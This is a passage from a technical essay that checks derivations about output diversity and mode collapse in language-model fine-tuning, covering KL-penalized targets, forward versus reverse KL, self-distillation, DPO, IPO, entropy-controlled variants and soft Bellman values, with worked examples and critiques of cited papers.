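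In the setting with varied rewards, the odds between pairs of responses are as extreme as claimed, but they don't determine how narrow the whole target distribution is. If a response is 22,000 times less likely than the best one, 22,000 responses like it together have as much probability as the best one. When responses are long, there can be an enormous number of slightly worse ones.

For a rough estimate, suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The target's rewards then follow a bell curve of the same width with a mean higher by σ²/β, and the target's KL divergence from the reference model is σ²/(2β²). If the reference model gives all its responses equal probability, the target's entropy is lower than the reference model's by exactly this divergence.

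If σ = 0.1 and the reference model has 50 nats of entropy per response, the target loses only 2 nats at β = 0.05. At β = 0.01, the calculated loss is all 50 nats, so hardly any variety is left. Of these two cases, the claim that the target has low entropy holds only at β = 0.01. Anyone applying the claim to a real objective should first measure how much rewards vary among the reference model's own responses.

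Whether a model has collapsed when rewards are equal depends on how collapse is defined. GX-Chen and colleagues informally call a target multimodal if all high-reward responses have high probability. The filtered model in the moon example fails this test because it gives Callisto only 5%, but the imbalance was already in the reference model. Dymetman instead regards the filtered model as the natural target and sees the danger in model families that can't represent it.

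Which view is right depends on the task. A model meant to predict what people say should keep the original proportions, as Hubinger argued in 2022. For a roll of a 20-sided die, the proportions should be equal, but if the reference model favors 17, the target distribution will too. GX-Chen and colleagues show that changing the rewards can even out the target, so the bias comes from this objective and not from a limit of reinforcement learning.

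Their own experiment shows that training can narrow a policy further than its target. They trained the small language model Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary KL penalty, at values of β from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one run collapsed to a single number. Most runs settled on 1, which the base model already favored, so some evidently settled on 2. Because the rewards are equal, the target keeps the base model's odds between the two numbers at any β, so it can't explain the runs that settled on the less likely number. It also can't explain the runs that always gave 1, unless the base model almost never gave 2. The experiment is therefore good evidence of collapse but weak evidence that the target caused it.

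*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a rival account, in which maximizing expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and the KL penalty only opposes it. This fairly describes the target distribution when rewards differ, since the reward term shifts probability toward the highest-reward response and the penalty limits that shift. When valid answers have equal rewards, expected reward is the same however probability is divided among them, so the pressure must come from how training optimizes the objective.

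### Why a forward-KL penalty does not guarantee coverage

A natural remedy is to replace the reverse KL penalty with forward KL. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual account that reverse KL is mode-seeking, while forward KL encourages a model to cover every region of its target. This account holds when the model can't match the target. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate it by fitting distributions to a target with several peaks. A single bell curve settles on one peak under reverse KL and stretches over all of them under forward KL, but a flexible distribution matches the target closely under both.

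Using forward KL as the penalty also changes the target itself. The objective becomes

$$J_{\mathrm{fwd}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) must be the same number for every response. Calling that number Λ and solving for the policy gives

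$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is slightly above the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. This form requires the reference model to give some probability to at least one highest-reward response.

If two responses have equal rewards, their denominators are equal, so their odds are again the same as under the reference policy. Callisto remains ten times rarer than Io with either KL penalty, so a forward-KL penalty doesn't guarantee coverage.

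When rewards differ, the forward KL penalty favors higher-reward responses much less strongly than reverse KL does. Suppose there are only two possible responses, with equal reference probabilities and a reward gap of 0.1. At β = 0.01, the odds favoring the better response are about 20 to 1 under forward KL and 22,000 to 1 under reverse KL. Since Λ is never more than β above the highest reward, a response whose reward is g below the best keeps at least β/(β + g) of its reference probability. The textbook intuition is therefore partly right, because the forward penalty protects responses that are slightly worse than the best.

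A forward KL penalty also preserves probability on wrong answers. In the moon example with 0/1 rewards and β = 0.1, Titan keeps 1.8% under a forward penalty and 0.001% under a reverse one. This could be one reason why reverse KL worked better on mathematics in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which compared the two penalties on a small model. The paper suggests that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematical reasoning.

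Adding a forward-KL penalty to an objective differs from minimizing forward KL to a target distribution, though the two are easy to confuse. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of the penalized objective is generally not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed distribution. Training the model to imitate samples from π* would minimize forward KL to π*, and fine-tuning only on high-reward responses approximates this. The code also needs checking, because the penalty in some versions of group relative policy optimization may have estimated forward KL when its designers intended reverse KL.

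### What a full-support proof leaves open

A distribution has full support if it gives every possible response a probability above zero. Some papers prove that their optimum has full support and conclude that collapse is impossible. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, do this for a model that learns to write flawed reasoning steps that another model must catch. They prove that the optimum is always positive because it is the reference probability times an exponential, and both are positive. They conclude that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

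The proof is correct, but it excludes only probabilities of exactly zero. The last column of the moon table also has full support, and a policy with those probabilities would answer Callisto about 999 times in 1,000. Titan has a positive probability too, so full support doesn't separate good answers from bad ones. Juneja and colleagues themselves remark that the optimum concentrates on the best-scoring actions as the penalty weight falls to zero, which is what most people mean by mode collapse.

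A theorem in *Evolving Language Models without Labels* does separate them. It shows that if the objective includes a small reward for differences between pairs of sampled responses, every optimum avoids wrong answers and gives each kind of correct solution some probability. That probability can still be tiny, and the theorem guarantees equal shares only when the kinds of solution are symmetric. A useful guarantee would give a numerical lower bound on the smallest share or on the entropy. For 0/1 rewards and a KL penalty, the formulas above already give the smallest share among valid answers, which is the probability the filtered model assigns to the rarest one.

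### The target of self-distillation

The same algebra works for objectives that contain no explicit reward. The total weight of the π ln π terms takes the place of β. The remaining terms are the average of some score under the policy, and that score acts as the reward as long as it doesn't depend on the policy.

On-policy self-distillation is a good test. One model serves as both teacher and student, and the teacher also sees a correct solution, the demonstration, in its prompt. The student writes its own responses and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on them. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, analyze a version in which the teacher is the fixed reference model. For a demonstration d, training minimizes

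$$\mathbb{E}_d\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x,d))\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x))$$

The total weight on π ln π is 1 + β, and the target is

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_d\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x,d)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]\right)$$

The reward is the logarithm, called pointwise conditional mutual information, which measures how much more likely the response becomes once the model has seen the demonstration. This reward can differ between two equally correct responses. The reference odds between them stay the same only if the demonstrations support both equally on average.

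Suppose a problem has two correct methods, and the reference model uses method A 60% of the time and method B 40%. Demonstrations come in the same proportions, and seeing one multiplies the odds of its method by ten. With β = 0, the target's odds for A are 1.5 × 10^(0.6 − 0.4), or about 2.4 to 1, so A rises to 70%. A 0/1 reward with a KL penalty would have left A at 60%. If the new policy becomes the teacher and supplies the demonstrations, A rises to 86% in the second round and 97% in the third. With an even split of demonstrations, A would stay at 60% in the first round, so the narrowing comes from both the objective and the mix of demonstrations the teacher sees.

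In practice the teacher changes, because most implementations, including the one in Nicolicioiu and colleagues' language-model experiments, use a running average of the student. Their simulation also builds its teacher from the current student. It has 100 actions, with two separate regions that earn equal reward. Group relative policy optimization covered both regions at every positive β they tried, while self-distillation ended in one region at every β. The formula for a fixed teacher doesn't predict the self-distillation result, since its target returns to the reference model as β grows. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the feedback loop than for the fixed target.

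The clearest evidence from language models comes from a task in which Qwen3-1.7B had to find a path through a graph. Several routes were correct, and each passed through a different category of names, such as birds or fruits. Self-distillation produced the fewest categories in 64 responses, and supplying varied demonstrations from other models didn't help. According to the formula, an even mix of demonstrations should preserve the reference odds, so either the varied demonstrations still favored some routes, or training narrowed the policy for another reason.

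They also tested models on multiple-choice science questions, using pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 sampled responses is correct. For Qwen3-8B, self-distillation averaged 72.7% on single attempts and 78.7% on pass@16, while group relative policy optimization averaged 71.9% and 83.6%. The gap on pass@16 fits the theory, but it is weak evidence about variety among correct solutions, because a model that guessed at random among four options would score 99% on pass@16.

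## Checking a preference-optimization derivation

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses that people have compared, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the standard objective, expected reward minus a reverse KL penalty. The exact optimum of that objective is therefore the stochastic policy derived earlier, the reference model reweighted by the exponential of reward over β. No step of the DPO derivation assumes that the policy is deterministic, and one step fails if it is. Low entropy arises when β approaches zero or when people's preference for one response approaches 100%.

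### The four steps of DPO

The derivation starts with a model of how people choose. In the Bradley-Terry model, every response has a score, and the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A reward gap of 0 means that people split evenly, a gap of 0.85 means that 70% prefer the first response, and a gap of 4.6 means that 99% do. No finite gap gives 100%. The model also fixes the scale of the reward, because the gap is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first response. This makes β easier to interpret than it would be with rewards in arbitrary units.

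The next step takes the closed-form optimum and solves it for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

The derivation fails if π* is deterministic, because the logarithm of a zero probability is undefined and no finite reward corresponds to that policy. It still holds if π* is only nearly deterministic. At β = 0.1, cutting a response's probability by a factor of a billion lowers its reward by just 2.1, so mild preferences are compatible with a policy that almost never varies.

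Z cancels again because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. This leaves each response with an implicit reward of β ln(π/π_ref). If a policy gives both responses probability zero, both implicit rewards are negative infinity and their difference is undefined.

The last step fits the policy to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

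$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

The KL penalty is no longer a separate term in the DPO loss, and β remains only as a multiplier. The policy enters only through the ratio of π(y_w) to π(y_l). If training halves both probabilities, the loss stays the same, and the freed probability can go to any other text. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) criticizes DPO for this, because DPO's regularization acts only on responses in the dataset. The loss and the original objective have the same optimum only if the data cover every possible response and the policy can represent any distribution.

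Rafailov and colleagues write that the KL term maintains diversity and prevents "mode-collapse to single high-reward answers". Their derivation guarantees only that every response the reference model can give keeps some probability. *Soft Preference Optimization* makes the opposite error by describing a limit of its own method as "a deterministic model akin to DPO". That description of DPO requires its regularization coefficient to be nearly zero, a condition the paper states elsewhere.

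### When one response always wins

Suppose every label in the data favors response A over response B. The Bradley-Terry model can match this only with an infinite reward gap. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that the optimal policy then gives B zero probability, whatever the value of β. The formula for the optimal policy divides the reward gap by β, and an infinite gap divided by any β is still infinite.

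Rafailov and colleagues show that the DPO gradient weights each pair by how strongly the implicit rewards favor the rejected response. This weight shrinks as the gap in favor of the preferred response grows, but it never reaches zero. If the labels on a pair are unanimous, the gap therefore keeps widening for as long as training continues.

Labels can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A and three of them label the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose A. With one label per pair, every observed preference is 0% or 100%. A real network uses the same weights for all its prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs partly offset each other. The infinite gap therefore occurs at the exact optimum on a finite dataset, and an actual training run may end far from it.

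Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also prove that DPO has the same optimum as training a reward model and then optimizing against it, even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their proof requires that a best-fitting reward exist, which rules out infinite rewards, so the two methods can differ when labels are unanimous. A separate reward model usually underfits because teams regularize it, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still restrains the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

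Their alternative is identity preference optimization (IPO). The standard objective in effect rewards the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% earns as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO rewards the win rate itself, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

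The DPO loss keeps falling as the log-ratio gap widens, whereas the IPO loss rises again once the gap passes 1/(2β). If response A is always preferred to B and the reference model gives them equal probability, the IPO optimum gives A a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. So β again limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but a small β still produces a nearly deterministic policy. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, IPO can multiply the reference model's odds between two responses by at most e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

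The evidence for IPO in that paper comes from toy problems. In one, the data compared each pair of three actions once, and one action beat both others. DPO converged to always choosing that action at every β, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when regularization was strong. The paper also reports that DPO eliminates an action that never wins. But the dataset it prints for that test leaves the action out of every pair, so neither loss depends on it, and the example isn't a clean comparison of the two methods.

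IPO's optimum is also unique only if the data can contain every response that the reference model can give. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that when one of three actions never appears in the data, infinitely many policies minimize the loss. This is normal for language models, since almost every possible response is missing from the data. The 2024 survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* states that an online version of IPO, which draws new responses during training, is equivalent to a game-theoretic method called Nash-MD.

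### When people disagree

Now suppose that 70% of people prefer A to B and that the reference model gives the two equal probability. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Dividing by β and taking the exponential gives the optimal odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 1 the policy gives A 70% of the time, the same as A's share of the preferences. At β = 0.1 it gives A about 99.98% of the time. The table shows the exact optimum for other preference splits when there are only two possible responses.

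| People who prefer A | A under DPO, β = 1 | A under DPO, β = 0.1 | A under IPO, β = 1 | A under IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 51% | 62% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | 55% | 88% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.99% | 60% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 99.3% |

Rafailov and colleagues used values of β from 0.05 to 5 in their experiment on the sentiment of film reviews. Given a 70% preference for response A, the optimal policy chooses A 54% of the time when β is 5 and favors it by 23 million to 1 when β is 0.05. The derivation holds for every value in that range, so citing it can't settle whether a trained model should give diverse responses.

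*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), by Xiao and co-authors, uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a minority's preference all but vanishes from the policy. The paper attributes this bias to KL regularization. The reference model contributes to the bias even at β = 1. If the reference model assigns A a probability of only 20%, the optimal policy assigns it 37%, although 70% of people prefer A.

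The paper's remedy is a preference-matching regularizer, meant to make the policy's probabilities agree with people's preferences. One way to get this agreement is to replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1. The optimal policy is then proportional to e^r, so the odds between any two responses equal the odds with which people prefer one to the other, and the reference model has no effect. The preference loss in *Soft Preference Optimization*, without the regularizer, has an optimum proportional to e^(r/α). Setting α = 1 therefore gives the same distribution, while letting α approach zero leaves only the highest-scoring response.

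A policy can match every pairwise preference and still rarely give a good response. Suppose one good response beats each of 1,000 bad ones 95% of the time, so its odds against each are 19 to 1. Under the matching policy, the bad responses together are about 53 times as likely as the good one, which appears less than 2% of the time. Any prompt has far more than 1,000 possible bad responses. A reference model can make them unlikely, and a regularizer that drops it needs another way to exclude them.

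The argument for mirroring the population's preferences is that it represents the minority. If 30% of people really want B but the policy always gives A, nobody who asks the model would learn that B has any support.

Rafailov and colleagues give the best-known argument against mirroring people's views in proportion. A model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but it shouldn't state the misconception as fact in half of its answers. Mirroring also does worse when the disagreement is purely about taste. If 70% of users prefer A and 30% prefer B, always choosing A suits 70% of users, as in Christiano's example of a single attempt, while giving A and B in proportion suits only 58%.

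A 70/30 split could come from two groups with settled tastes, or from people who all slightly prefer A and label inconsistently. The Bradley-Terry model gives both the same score gap. Always giving A is right if the labels are just noisy, but settled tastes are a reason to keep B available, and it would be better to find out which user wants it. The split alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so someone choosing β has to find out separately, for instance by asking the same people to label the same pairs twice.

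### A derivation that drops the entropy term

Najafi and Fyshe (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, state their simplification openly. They split the KL penalty into two parts, which turns the standard objective into

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] + \beta H(\pi), \qquad R(y) = r(y) + \beta \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

They then simplify it "by ignoring the entropy term" and maximize the logarithm of the expected exponentiated reward:

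$$J_{\mathrm{MML}}(\pi) = \ln \sum_y \pi(y)\,e^{R(y)}$$

A point mass on a response with the highest R maximizes this objective. The sum is a weighted average of e^R, so the argument for plain expected reward applies again, and taking the logarithm doesn't change which policy is best. If only one response has the highest R, the point mass on it is the only optimal policy.

Even when all valid answers have equal rewards, the optimal policy can give only one of them, because R also contains the reference probability. In the moon example, where the reference model answers Io 40% of the time and every correct name has a reward of 1, Io has the highest R at every positive β, so the optimal policy always answers Io. Under the standard objective, Io would make up only about half of the valid answers.

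The omitted term is also large. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, estimated the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter reference model at about 375 nats per response on one instruction dataset. At β = 0.1, that entropy corresponds to about 37 units of reward, while a 70/30 preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85.

The loss that Najafi and Fyshe actually train with has a different optimum. Their method, MMPO, replaces the sum over all responses with just the preferred and the rejected one. Each gets a score s, which is its log-probability under the policy plus a number calculated from the reference model. They also add a DPO-style term to reinforce the preference. The code printed in the paper minimizes

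$$L = -\ln\left(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}\right) - \ln \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

But ln σ(s_w − s_l) equals s_w − ln(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}). The two logarithms of the sum cancel, leaving

$$L = -s_w = -\ln \pi(y_w) + \text{constant}$$

This is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The rejected response drops out of the gradient, and so does β, which affects only the constant. In the 70/30 example, the loss is lowest when the policy gives A 70% of the time, whatever the value of β. A derivation whose optimum is a point mass has thus ended in a loss whose optimum mirrors people's choices. (If the data contain only one preferred response per prompt, an exact fit would still be a point mass, as with any fine-tuning on single answers.)

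Najafi and Fyshe report that MMPO is far less sensitive to β than DPO, and they attribute this mainly to how they normalize and subtract scores. The cancellation is a simpler explanation, and it changes what their comparison with DPO is evidence for.

They trained four models and compared each with its version from before preference training, with two language models judging the answers to 805 questions. The table gives each method's highest win rate and its average accuracy on ten language-understanding tests at the same point.

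| Model size | MMPO win rate | DPO win rate | MMPO accuracy | DPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 68.1% | 16.3% | 34.1% | 32.8% |
| 360 million | 67.5% | 71.8% | 36.5% | 35.0% |
| 1 billion | 67.3% | 51.5% | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| 8 billion | 63.4% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 57.4% |

MMPO won clearly on two of the models. For both, the hyperparameter search had chosen a DPO learning rate of 0.0005, which is 10 times the rate for the 360-million-parameter model and 50 times the rate for the largest. A DPO model that loses to its own starting point 84% of the time has probably failed to train properly. At the lower learning rates, DPO had a slightly higher win rate than MMPO. The results suggest that fine-tuning on preferred responses is a reliable baseline for small models, but they provide little evidence about the effect of leaving out entropy.

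Two further runs on the 360-million model address that question more directly. The first removed the DPO-style term, leaving the logarithm of the sum, which is closest to the derived objective. Win rates rose slightly and peak accuracy fell. The second added an entropy bonus to the full loss, which made both worse. Najafi and Fyshe approximated that bonus with next-token entropy and tested it at a single β, and they caution that the result doesn't mean the full KL penalty is irrelevant.

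None of these experiments measured diversity. The paper doesn't report the trained models' entropy, the number of distinct answers or pass@k, and its win rates use only one response per question.

### When DPO sharpens a policy and when it smooths one

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the entropy term and let the user set its weight. Their method, H-DPO, multiplies the entropy part of the KL penalty by a number α, and the optimum becomes

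$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1/\alpha}\, \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha\beta}\right)$$

Setting α = 1 gives DPO. As α approaches zero, the entropy term vanishes and the optimum approaches the point mass that maximizes Najafi and Fyshe's derived objective. In code, the only change to the DPO loss is to multiply the policy's log-probabilities by αβ instead of β, while still multiplying the reference model's log-probabilities by β.

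Unlike β, α changes the odds between equally good answers. If the reference model makes one answer 10 times as likely as another equally good one, the optimal policy makes it about 18 times as likely at α = 0.8 and 6.8 times as likely at α = 1.2. With α below 1, the objective itself narrows the policy even when every valid answer earns the same reward.

Omura and colleagues call a more deterministic policy "a beneficial feature rather than a problem". They point out that people often sample from language models at a temperature below 1, which sharpens the distribution after training, and they would rather sharpen it through the training objective. They also show that using reverse KL to fit a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks can place the curve between them. That example matters less for a language model, which can represent both peaks.

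Their experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model with three random seeds per setting. Lowering α from 1 to 0.8 reduced entropy (evidently per token) from 1.32 to 0.98. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 26.4% at α = 1 to 28.8% at α = 0.9, but scores varied by around two points between seeds. A small α also gave better pass@k on GSM8K. On the coding test HumanEval, the order reversed when k exceeded 100, and α = 1.1 did best.

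Omura and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a mathematics problem has one correct answer, while many programs can solve the same coding task. Their results are a reason to set α by task. To choose it, they suggest training once with ordinary DPO and then varying the sampling temperature. If a lower temperature improves the score, an α below 1 should help, and if it worsens the score, α should be above 1.

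Won and colleagues ask what in the preference data makes DPO sharpen or smooth a policy. They divide the trained policy's probability for each response by the reference model's and rescale the ratios to sum to 1. They call the result the differential information distribution. It is highest for the responses whose probability training increased by the largest factor. They assume that both policies give every response a positive probability, as the log-ratio requires.

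They claim that the differential information distribution should have lower entropy than the reference model if the policy sharpens that model, and higher entropy if the policy smooths it. They support this with a qualitative argument, then infer sharpening or smoothing from the entropy, but that reverse inference can fail. Suppose the reference model answers Io 90% of the time and Europa 10%, and training changes this to 45% and 55%. The ratios of new to old probability are 0.5 and 5.5, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a distribution with an entropy of 0.29 nats. That is below the reference model's 0.33, which would indicate sharpening, but the policy's own entropy has more than doubled to 0.69.

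The account is meant to explain log-likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of even the preferred responses. Won and colleagues attribute this to smoothing, arguing that because instruction data reward many qualities at once, learning from them spreads probability away from the reference model's peaks. On two instruction datasets, the entropy they estimated from the preferences was higher than the reference model's, and the probability of preferred responses did fall.

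This evidence is weaker than it looks. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between two responses' probabilities, so both can lose probability to a third response without the policy becoming more spread out. The entropy estimates also disagree, although in theory the two methods used estimate the same distribution once training has converged. On the Magpie-Pro dataset, a policy fitted to the preferences alone gave 694 to 882 nats per response, against 418 for the reference model. The four DPO-trained policies gave 236 to 426 nats, and only one exceeded 418, though Won and colleagues mark the lowest estimate as a possible outlier.

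Won and colleagues also ran an experiment that is useful apart from the theory. They built a variant of DPO that raises the probability of preferred responses without raising that of rejected ones. It did better than DPO on questions that test knowledge and reasoning, but usually did worse on open-ended instructions. On one open-ended benchmark, for example, it won 24.0% of comparisons, while DPO won 25.4% to 30.0%. This fits the view that sharpening suits tasks with one answer, although the variant changes more than the policy's entropy.

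### A checklist for a new derivation

1. Find any step that takes the logarithm of a policy's probability. It needs every response involved to have a probability above zero, so a later step can't substitute a deterministic policy.
2. Look for dropped terms and limits, such as "ignoring entropy", β going to zero or a response that always wins. Check whether the next step uses only the objective's value or also the policy that maximizes it.
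3. Solve for the optimum with two responses, once with equal rewards and once with a 70/30 preference, at the β that the experiments use.
4. Count the labels per pair. If most pairs have only one, find out what keeps the reward gap finite, such as a regularized reward model, a bounded loss or early stopping.
5. Simplify the loss in the code and compare its optimum with that of the derived objective.
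6. Check whether the experiments drew several responses per prompt. If they didn't, a good score is compatible with a collapsed policy.

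## Checking a soft reinforcement learning derivation

The DPO derivation treats a whole response as one choice. Reinforcement learning usually works token by token, so its derivations also need the value of an unfinished response, which is the expected return from that point on. A soft value counts entropy, or closeness to the reference model, as part of that return. Low-entropy assumptions tend to enter at the step that replaces a smoothed maximum over next tokens with an ordinary maximum.

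### The soft Bellman equation

Let s be the prompt and the text so far, a the next token, and s′ the text after adding a. Q(s, a) is the value of choosing a, and V(s) is the value of s before the choice. For the standard objective with a KL penalty,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s) + V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \beta \ln \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \pi^*(a|s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

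V is zero once the response has ended. The first line is the soft Bellman equation, which propagates value from later tokens to earlier ones. Its middle term comes from splitting the KL penalty into a reward of β ln π_ref and an entropy bonus. Najafi and Fyshe made the same split for whole responses, and *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) makes it for single tokens.

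The log-sum-exp formula for V gives the maximum, over all policies, of the average Q plus the entropy bonus. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) points out that this one-step problem is strictly concave, so only one policy, the softmax on the right, reaches the maximum.

Multiplying the softmax probabilities of all the tokens in a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where the value V of the prompt alone is β ln Z. The token-by-token derivation therefore gives the same optimum as before, and no step requires the policy to be deterministic. These derivations often assume deterministic transitions, which only means that adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text.

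### Reading a model's logits as values

A language model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The optimal policy above is also a softmax, so *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) interprets a DPO model's logits as Q-values, after multiplying them by β if the model samples at temperature 1. Adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the policy, so the logits determine Q only up to a constant.

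By this reading, every language model is optimal for some reward. That includes a model that has collapsed, so the result can't show whether a good policy has low entropy. It does give the implicit reward a meaning for single tokens:

$$\beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

The right-hand side is the token's advantage, which is the value of choosing that token minus the value of the text before it. Summing over a whole response cancels these text values except the prompt's. Two responses to the same prompt share that value, so the DPO loss stays the same.

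Rafailov and colleagues use an ordinary maximum only in their experiments, when they generate text. They used beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most probable ones. They show that this search maximizes reward plus β ln π_ref, which is the objective without its entropy term. On summaries of Reddit posts, five beams improved win rates by 10–15%, but more beams produced much longer and worse summaries. Searching for a single best response can thus help when a user wants one summary, even if training kept the policy stochastic. The test scored one summary per post, so it didn't measure variety.

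The paper also explains why DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses, a drop that Won and colleagues attribute to smoothing. The implicit reward, averaged over the reference model's own responses, equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), so it must fall once the policy moves away from the reference model. Teams often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, which makes those responses resemble its own, so sharpening alone can cause the drop. For example, if a policy goes from an even split between two answers to 90/10, the average of their log-probabilities falls by 0.51.

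Transitions stop being deterministic when a model uses tools, because the same search may return different pages. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that β times the log-ratio still equals the advantage here. But these advantages no longer add up to the total reward, because part of the reward depends on whether each tool result was better or worse than expected.

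Oh and colleagues extend their result to training without a KL penalty by assuming that the policy's probabilities stay close to the reference model's. Clipping, the usual way to keep them close, limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version, but many updates can still carry it far from the reference. If the policy has collapsed, its log-ratios are not guaranteed to be advantages.

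### What a maximum throws away

If N next tokens have the same value Q, the soft value is Q + β ln N, while an ordinary maximum gives Q. The gap of β ln N is the largest possible for any choice among N tokens. With 50 tokens and β = 0.05, it is about 0.2.

These gaps add up along a response. Suppose a response has 20 branching points with 50 equally good options at each, and the text between them is fixed. With an entropy bonus, the options add

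$$20 \times 0.05 \times \ln 50 \approx 3.9$$

to a return whose reward is at most 1.

The error is the same size with a KL penalty. Suppose the reference model spreads its probability evenly over the 50 options at each point and every resulting response is correct. The reference model is then already optimal, and the true value is 1. Taking the maximum of Q, with β ln π_ref inside it, gives 1 − 3.9 = −2.9 because any particular response is very improbable. The same calculation gives 0 for an opening that always leads to one fixed wrong answer. The maximum therefore ranks certain failure above certain success, only because the success can take many forms.

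Replacing the softmax with the single best token makes the policy a point mass. If the derivation only replaces the log-sum-exp in V with a maximum, the policy stays random but has the wrong probabilities. For example, suppose one opening leads to a single correct answer and another leads to 50 correct answers, all with equal rewards. With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy gives each of the 51 answers the same probability, so the first opening gets 2%. With a maximum in V, both openings have the same value, so the first gets 50%. The policy's entropy falls from 3.93 to 2.65 nats per response.

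### The value of an unfinished response

With a verifiable reward, the soft value depends on a single number, the probability P that the reference model will finish correctly from the text so far. For deterministic transitions, *PITA* (2025) gives the value as β times the logarithm of the reference model's average of exp(r/β). A correct ending contributes e^(1/β) and an incorrect one contributes 1, so

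$$V = \beta \ln\!\left(1 - P + P e^{1/\beta}\right) \approx 1 + \beta \ln P$$

The approximation holds when β is small enough for P e^(1/β) to be much larger than 1. At β = 0.05, it holds if P is one in a million but fails if P is one in a billion. The table gives exact values.

| Chance of finishing correctly | Value at β = 0.5 | Value at β = 0.05 | Value at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.955 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
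| 50% | 0.717 | 0.965 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 0.031 | 0.770 | 0.995 |
| One in a million | 0.000 | 0.309 | 0.986 |

*Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the two limits. As β grows, the value approaches the reference model's average reward, which here is P. As β shrinks, it approaches the highest available reward, which is 1 for every text the reference model has any chance of completing correctly.

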